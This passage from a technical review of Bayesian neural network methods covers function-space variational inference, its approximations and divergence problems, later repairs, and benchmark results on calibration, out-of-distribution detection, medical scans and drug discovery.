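where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance S, the outputs at a set of inputs X are also Gaussian, with mean f(X; m) and covariance J(X)SJ(X)ᵀ, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. They do this once around the mean of q and once around the mean of the prior. Very wide networks stay close to such an expansion throughout training, but FSVI applies it to networks of ordinary width, where it is accurate only if the weights vary little. It is therefore least reliable for a prior with large variances, which is the kind that expresses high uncertainty.

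The covariance takes a lot of computation for millions of weights, so the second approximation calculates only the last layer's contribution exactly. For the earlier layers, FSVI draws one random set of weights and adds the resulting shift to the mean. More draws would come closer to the full linearised distribution, but they would turn the Gaussian into a mixture of Gaussians, to which the exact formula for the divergence doesn't apply.

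Third, FSVI replaces the supremum with a maximum over a few sampled sets of inputs, called context points. At each training step it computes the divergence on each set and subtracts the largest value.

The approximations enter only through this penalty. FSVI draws weights from q and runs the original network both to compute the fit to the data and to make predictions after training. Laplace methods, which fit a Gaussian around one trained network, often predict with the linearised version instead. Using the original network for predictions keeps its full flexibility, but the variance that the penalty controls is not exactly the variance of the predictions.

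### What happens at a context point

Suppose there is one context point, and the prior for the output there is N(0, 4), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. An output distribution with mean μ and variance v then costs

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\Big[\ln\frac{4}{v}+\frac{v}{4}-1+\frac{\mu^2}{4}\Big].$$

A confident output N(5, 0.01) has a penalty of about 5.62, with 3.1 due to its mean being far from zero and 2.5 due to its narrowness. An uncertain output N(0.5, 3) has a penalty of about 0.05. If the output is the raw score of a two-class classifier, the confident one gives a probability of 99% and the uncertain one an average probability of about 58%. Training moves the network towards the uncertain output unless nearby training data support the confident one.

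The choice of context points therefore determines where the network learns to be uncertain. Rudner and colleagues call it a "problem-specific modeling choice" and use two kinds of context points for images. The first kind is monochrome images, in which each colour channel is filled with one pixel value picked at random from the training images. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, half the context points were of this kind and half came from the current training batch. The second kind comes from a related dataset. For FashionMNIST this was KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and for CIFAR-10 it was CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They tuned the prior variance and the number of context points for the best log-likelihood on held-out training data, so this tuning did not use the unfamiliar test images.

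This resembles the common practice of building outlier detectors by training a classifier to predict equal class probabilities for sample outliers. Sun and colleagues acknowledged a similar overlap when they described Noise Contrastive Priors as "somewhat similar in spirit" to their own work. That method, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, adds a noise-based prior on outputs to the ordinary weight-space objective.

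One difference is that equal class probabilities from a single network look like aleatoric uncertainty, whereas FSVI also encourages disagreement between draws of the weights. An output distribution N(0, 0.01) at the context point above would give probabilities close to 50%, but the penalty would still be 2.5 because the draws agree. The resemblance is still strong when the context points come from a related dataset. KMNIST and the digits used as test outliers for FashionMNIST are both handwritten characters on a plain background, so detecting the digits is partly a test of how well the context points were chosen.

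### How accurate the computed objective is

With the exact divergence, F(q) is a lower bound on the log probability of the training targets under the model, and raising it brings q closer to the true posterior over functions. The computed version has neither guarantee, because it relies on sampling and linearisation. A maximum over sampled sets cannot exceed the supremum, so sampling makes the penalty too small, while linearisation can make it too small or too large. Rudner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the supremum is "crude" and that the overall estimator is biased.

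Sun and colleagues found that the objective for a finite set is again a lower bound if the set contains every training input, though including them all is usually impractical. They also tried searching for the set with the largest divergence, as the theorem suggests, but the resulting networks generalised poorly. The search tended to pick points near the training data, which left nothing to enforce the prior elsewhere. So they sampled their sets from both the training data and the wider region where they wanted predictions, and averaged the divergence instead of maximising it.

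Burt and colleagues tested this sampling on Bayesian linear regression, where they could compute the true posterior. Drawing a new random set at each step matched the posterior best, but all the approximations they tested overfitted to some extent, as one would expect when the penalty is too small. They did not test FSVI's maximum, which has the same weakness.

Sun and colleagues also had to estimate the gradient of the divergence from samples, whereas FSVI has a formula for it. Rudner and colleagues present this as the reason their method works on images and large networks. The advantage is less clear on small problems. In Rudner and colleagues' own comparison on six regression datasets, FSVI had a lower average error on five but a higher one on Boston house prices (3.63 against 2.38). In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*,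 Cinquin and Bamler (2024) ran both methods on 11 regression datasets, and Sun and colleagues' method had the higher average test log-likelihood on eight.

### When the divergence is infinite

Burt and colleagues also raised a more basic objection to function-space inference. Suppose the approximate posterior contains only straight lines, while the prior is a GP over smooth curves. Either could produce any pair of outputs at two inputs, but at three inputs the outputs of the approximate posterior always lie on a line. The GP gives such outputs probability zero, so the divergence between the two is infinite. A neural network also has a finite number of parameters, and Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence between such a model and a GP is infinite under weak conditions, provided the GP does not itself reduce to finitely many parameters. They prove the same for two networks with one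 hidden layer but different widths.

This applies to Sun and colleagues' objective whenever the prior is such a GP. They had noted that the divergence could be infinite, and used measurement sets of fixed size to keep the computed objective finite. Rudner and colleagues respond by restricting the prior. They put a Gaussian distribution on the weights of the same architecture and use the resulting distribution over functions as the prior, so the data processing inequality applies.

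With this restriction, FSVI loses much of what made function-space priors attractive. Cinquin and Bamler object that it inherits the difficulties of specifying a prior on weights, since its prior on functions is a weight prior passed through the network. FSVI cannot use the periodic prior from the sine-wave example. Users can still control how uncertain the prior is about the outputs and at which inputs the penalty applies.

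The guarantee of a finite divergence also weakens once FSVI linearises the network. The inequality holds only if both distributions pass through the same mapping, but linearising around different means gives different mappings. The computed penalty can still be finite on a small context set. If the set has more points than the linearised model has free directions, the two output distributions generally occupy different subspaces, and the divergence is infinite for the same reason as with the straight lines. Cinquin and Bamler report that FSVI runs into instability in practice, which they attribute to numerical errors that make the two supports differ. FSVI controls this instability by adding a little noise to the covariances.

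### Later repairs

Several later methods keep GP priors and replace the divergence. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. But maximising the new objective is no longer equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the true posterior.

Cinquin and Bamler instead add a small variance γ to both distributions before comparing them, which makes the divergence finite for any pair of Gaussians. The penalty then depends on γ. In a direction where the prior has variance 1 and the network has none, the penalty is about 5.3 for γ = 10⁻⁵ and 11.0 for γ = 10⁻¹⁰, and it grows without limit as γ shrinks. They used the method to model ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements taken by drifting buoys, with a prior that encodes the physics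 of fluids. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.034 for FSVI. A plain GP with the same kind of physics-based prior had a lower error than both, at 0.013.

*FSP-Laplace* avoids the divergence. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues train a single network to fit the data while penalising functions that are implausible under a GP prior, then fit a Gaussian around the result. They cannot compute the penalty exactly either, so they approximate it at a set of context points.

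*Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies function-space inference to the deep ensemble. The method uses the members' average and covariance to define a GP, and trains all the members together to bring that GP close to the posterior. Unlike the NTKGP ensemble, it handles classification without turning labels into numerical targets, but it has no theorem corresponding to the NTKGP ensemble's. Deng and colleagues concede that objectives of this kind are often ill-defined, and they rely on experiments to show that theirs works.

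*Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) still requires the approximating family to be compatible with a reference distribution to keep the divergence finite. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) avoids this requirement by scoring functions under a GP at a finite number of points, which in effect modifies the weight prior. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) notes that the user must also choose where to place such points.

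*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) returns to distributions over weights but separates weight changes that alter the function on the training data from those that alter it elsewhere. This allows correlations between weights that MFVI leaves out and, without using a function-space divergence, addresses the redundancy that Kurle and colleagues identified.

### Learning tasks in sequence

A network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. To reduce this forgetting, *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2022), which Teh co-wrote, uses the approximate posterior from each task as the prior for the next. The context points include a small set of stored inputs from earlier tasks, so the penalty discourages changes to the network's outputs at those inputs while still allowing the weights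 to change.

The penalty also depends on the network's earlier uncertainty, so confident predictions are harder to change than uncertain ones. In the formula for a single context point, moving the mean output by 1 adds 50 to the penalty if the earlier variance was 0.01, but only 0.125 if it was 4. A simplified version ignores correlations between context points, which avoids inverting matrices and makes computation grow only linearly with the number of points. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) extends the approach to mixtures of Gaussians.

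Teh had earlier worked with Michalis Titsias and colleagues on a related method that applied only to Bayesian linear models on top of learned features. The 2022 method treats all the weights as uncertain. On permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of the digits differently, it reached an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.3% for the earlier method and 97.2% for a method based on GPs. When a single output layer had to learn the digits a few classes at a time, the 2022 method reached 92.9% and the GP-based method 90.6%, while a rival that also penalised changes in outputs, but did not train its variances, reached only 35.3%.

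## What the experiments found about calibration and unfamiliar data

An NTKGP ensemble of very wide networks makes less confident predictions than a standard ensemble. It should therefore do slightly worse where confidence is justified and better where the data differ from the training data. Teh and colleagues tested this with networks of ordinary size on one regression problem and two image problems.

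### Where caution helped

The Flight Delays dataset lists flights from 2008 in date order. Teh and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on the first 700,000 records and tested them on five blocks of 100,000. The first block came directly after the training data, and the others began at records 2, 3, 4 and 5 million. Each network predicted both a delay and a noise variance for each flight. This goes slightly beyond the theory, because the Bayesian interpretation holds only for a fixed noise level.

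The NTKGP ensembles had a slightly worse negative log-likelihood than standard ensembles where the data had barely changed, and a better one on the later blocks. The trend was not smooth, as the block starting at 4 million was easier than the one starting at 3 million, perhaps because of the season. Teh and his colleagues then pooled the five blocks and kept only predictions with a variance below some limit. The NTKGP ensembles had the lower error at every limit, and the gap was largest among the most confident predictions.

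For the first image test, He and colleagues trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on both digits and letters from another set, NotMNIST. On the digits alone, the NTKGP ensembles had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher than the rival methods. On the combined data, where every answer for a letter counts as wrong, their error rate among predictions with confidence above 0.6 was over 15 points lower than any rival's, because they gave fewer letters a confident label. The networks were simple enough for the researchers to compute the infinite-width prediction as well, and the larger NTKGP ensembles came close to it on both digits and letters, which links the gain to the effect the theory describes.

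The second image test gave a different result. It used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a mix of those and street-view house numbers (SVHN). The NTKGP ensembles were among the most accurate on the photographs but had no clear advantage on the mix.

### The scale of the targets

The difference may come from the size of the training targets, which does not depend on the images. Teh and his colleagues treat classification as regression, with a target of κ for the right class and 0 for the others. The random function added to each member stays the same size during training. Suppose the members' outputs for "cat" have a spread of 1 on an unfamiliar photograph. If κ is 1, the spread is as large as the gap between "cat" and "not cat", and the members disagree about the label. If κ is 10, the spread is a tenth of the gap and they mostly agree. Larger targets therefore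 tend to give more confident predictions.

In the main experiments, He and colleagues chose κ separately for each method, trying a few values matched to the size of its untrained outputs and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. Validation accuracy depends only on familiar data, so choosing κ this way can make a method less cautious on unfamiliar data without the loss showing up in the validation score. When they gave every method the same κ, the NTKGP ensembles became slightly less accurate on the CIFAR-10 photographs but now did better than the others on the mix of photographs and house numbers.

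That comparison probably makes them look slightly better than they are. The shared κ came from the NTK, the larger kernel, so it was higher than the same rule would have given for a standard ensemble and would have made that ensemble more confident than usual. On the other hand, the variance of the initial weights suited standard networks. Teh and his colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and low confidence on unfamiliar data as a problem for all ensembles.

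He and colleagues report likelihood for the flights, and classification error, error against confidence, and entropy for the images. They don't use ECE to measure calibration in any of these tests. Before scoring the image ensembles, they applied temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data. This corrected the average confidence of both the standard and NTKGP ensembles on familiar images, but the standard ensemble was still more confident on the letters.

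### How much the context images contributed

Rudner and colleagues did report ECE for FSVI, along with the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. Their CIFAR-10 results are averages over ten runs with ResNet-18, a standard image network:

| Method | ECE | AUROC for detecting SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.043 | 94.65 |
| FSVI, monochrome context | 0.034 | 94.76 |
| FSVI, CIFAR-100 context | 0.026 | 98.07 |
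| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 98.04 |
| FSVI ensemble, monochrome context | 0.013 | 99.19 |

With monochrome context images, a single FSVI model had a better ECE than an ordinary network but almost the same AUROC. The 0.11-point difference in AUROC is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Using CIFAR-100 photographs as the context instead raised AUROC by another 3.3 points, nearly all of the gain in detection.

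House numbers look little like CIFAR-100 photographs, so FSVI did not simply see the test outliers in advance, but it did learn from photographs that the other methods lacked. Training a plain classifier to give equal class probabilities on the same CIFAR-100 images would show more directly how much the Bayesian part helps, but the comparison does not include such a classifier.

The deep ensemble used no extra images and reached the same AUROC as the best single FSVI model. It also had a lower ECE and higher accuracy (95.1% against 93.6%), though it required training several networks. The table's strongest evidence for FSVI is in its last row, where an ensemble of FSVI models with only monochrome context beat the ordinary ensemble on both scores.

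On FashionMNIST, the monochrome images were much more useful. They raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 87.0% for a single network to 96.2%, and KMNIST context raised it to 99.8%. A deep ensemble reached 89.2%. ECE fell from 0.037 for the single network to 0.012 with monochrome images and 0.010 with KMNIST, compared with 0.019 for the ensemble.

Rudner and colleagues also tested FSVI on distorted versions of familiar images. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, FSVI with CIFAR-100 context and the deep ensemble were both right about 81.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for a single network. When the researchers rotated handwritten digits, FSVI's predictions deteriorated the least among the four models they plotted, and its uncertainty was the highest.

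These scores depend heavily on how each laboratory trains its networks. In the DUQ experiments two years earlier, a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.3%. That is 4.7 points below the 98.0% here, a larger difference than the gain from the CIFAR-100 context.

### Eye scans from another country

In 2021, Neil Band and colleagues, including Rudner and Gal, published a medical benchmark that is closer to the way people would use these estimates. It covers diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can damage sight and that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. The networks learn from American scans to tell sight-threatening disease from milder or no disease. The benchmark then tests them on other American scans and on scans from India taken with cheaper but more modern equipment.

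Rudner and colleagues used the benchmark to test selective prediction, in which a model refers the scans it is most uncertain about to an expert. AUROC is the chance that a scan with sight-threatening disease gets a higher disease score than one without. If a model's uncertainty is reliable, its AUROC should rise as it refers more scans. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the competing methods, randomly switches off parts of the network at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes.

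| Method | US scans, no referral | US scans, 70% referred | Indian scans, no referral | Indian scans, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| MFVI | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 65.3 |
| FSVI | 88.5 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 77.2 |
| Deep ensemble (three networks) | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 67.4 |

Referral helped every method on American scans but made most of them worse on Indian scans. There, FSVI fell from 94.1% with no referral to 77.2% with 70% of scans referred, and dropout and the deep ensemble fell further. Plain MFVI, the weakest method on American scans, still scored 93.0%.

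FSVI's accuracy on the Indian scans it retained rose slightly over the same range, from 87.6% to 89.8%, even though its AUROC fell. This can happen if the confident mistakes are mainly on the less common class. Suppose a model keeps 300 scans, of which 270 are healthy and 30 diseased, and confidently calls them all healthy. Its accuracy is 90%, but if the diseased scans score no higher than the healthy ones, its AUROC is 50%. A clinic that looked only at accuracy would miss this failure, and the referral system would not send those 30 patients to a doctor.

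Rudner and colleagues conclude in the main text that dropout was the only method to beat FSVI. This is roughly right for single models without referral. But on the Indian scans with 70% referred, MFVI was almost 16 points ahead of FSVI, more than three times FSVI's standard error of 4.6. They are more accurate in the appendix, where they write that "no method consistently performs best" on the shifted data.

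### Molecules unlike the training set

Drug discovery suits FSVI better than the image benchmarks do. Chemists have measured only a small, biased sample of possible drug molecules, and they most want predictions for molecules unlike those they have tried. They also have large catalogues of untested molecules, which can serve as context points. In *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (2023), Klarner, Rudner and colleagues, with Teh as last author, used two million drug-like molecules as context points and called the method Q-SAVI. Its prior favours high uncertainty in regions that the training data do not cover.

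They trained it to predict which of 8,150 molecules act against malaria parasites. To vary the difficulty, they divided the data into training and test sets in four ways: at random, by the molecules' core structure, by molecular weight, and by clustering, which made the two sets as different as possible. They encoded each molecule in two ways, so each division gives two scores per method.

With the clustered division, Q-SAVI separated active from inactive molecules with an AUROC of 60.6% in one encoding and 60.3% in the other, against 58.9% and 57.1% for a deep ensemble. Q-SAVI also led when they divided the data by weight. When they divided it by core structure, Q-SAVI did slightly better than the ensemble in one encoding and worse in the other. With the random division, the ensemble led in both encodings, by 72.0% to 70.8% and by 71.0% to 68.1%. The prior therefore helped most on the largest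 shifts, as intended, but a score near 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The quality of the probabilities improved less consistently. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On the clustered division, Q-SAVI scored 0.130 and the ensemble 0.133 in one encoding, but in the other Q-SAVI scored 0.112 and the ensemble 0.110. On the division by weight, Q-SAVI had the best score in both encodings.

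Klarner and colleagues chose each method's settings on a validation set split off in the same way as the test set. This gave every method a chance to adapt to the kind of shift it would face in testing, which the usual tuning on familiar data does not.

They also tested Q-SAVI on the three most shifted of 15 datasets from the drug company Merck, where the test molecules came later than the training molecules. Merck had anonymised the molecules, so the context points came from the remaining datasets instead of a public catalogue. Q-SAVI had the lowest squared error in all six comparisons. In one of them, its error was 0.682, against 0.768 for an ordinary network. The other methods were linear regressions, random forests and single networks, so this test does not show whether a deep ensemble would have done as well.

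### Later comparisons

Other groups have tested some of these ideas, with mixed results. In Cinquin and Bamler's regression experiments, for example, FSVI did worse than Sun and colleagues' older method on most datasets. Deng and colleagues criticised the NTKGP ensemble but did not include it in their main experiments. They compared their own function-space ensemble with standard ensembles and with randomised priors, using ten networks each on CIFAR-10. Their ensemble reached 94.7% accuracy and a standard ensemble 93.4%, but adding an ordinary weight penalty raised the standard ensemble to 94.6%. Without that weight penalty, their method reached only 93.7%, so the function-space penalty was not enough on its own to prevent overfitting in a deep network. The function-space penalty did help on unfamiliar data, where their ensemble made fewer confident errors on a mix of CIFAR-10 and house numbers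 and had a lower ECE on corrupted photographs.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that ensembles typically outperform BNNs. Such claims are difficult to check because methods come with their own software and tests, as the Munich Center for Machine Learning describes in its announcement *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026). In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran 23 methods under the same conditions. The comparison covers MFVI, dropout, Laplace methods, DUQ and deep ensembles, but not FSVI or the NTKGP ensemble.

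In their larger test, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, which was already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs. For selective prediction, they measured average accuracy as the share of rejected cases rose from none to nearly all. They also tested detection of unfamiliar images, both "near" ones, which show objects similar to ImageNet's but from other classes, and "far" ones, which show textures or wild plants and animals.

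| Method on ImageNet | Selective prediction (%) | AUROC, near (%) | AUROC, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| MFVI | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Laplace | 91.6 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

The deep ensemble was the best method at selective prediction, though only 0.8 points better than a single network. It gained less than one point on near images and about four on far images, where a Laplace approximation gained as much. The scores of 98% and 99% in the earlier papers came from much easier pairs of datasets, such as photographs and house numbers, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would detect an unfamiliar breed of dog.

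The credal wrapper also uses an ensemble, but represents its predictions as a set of plausible probability distributions instead of averaging them. It detected unfamiliar images better than the deep ensemble on ImageNet, and by a larger margin on CIFAR-10, where it reached 95.2% on far images and the deep ensemble reached 92.8%. Detection can therefore depend on how one measures the disagreement between networks as well as on how one trains them, which is the focus of both of Teh's central papers.

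MFVI did badly at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, scoring 83.5% on images far from the training data against 91.2% for a single network. DUQ also scored below the single network, at 90.2%, although it had beaten a deep ensemble on clothing images in 2020.

Hofman and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty helps in choosing which examples to label next, one of the main reasons for estimating it. In theory, labels are most useful where more data would reduce uncertainty the most. On CIFAR-10, ensembles learned faster than a single network, but mainly because they were already better predictors. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, a single network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5% accuracy over the course of training. A deep ensemble averaged 78.3% when the new examples were those with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and 85.7% when they were those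 with the highest total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are especially informative.
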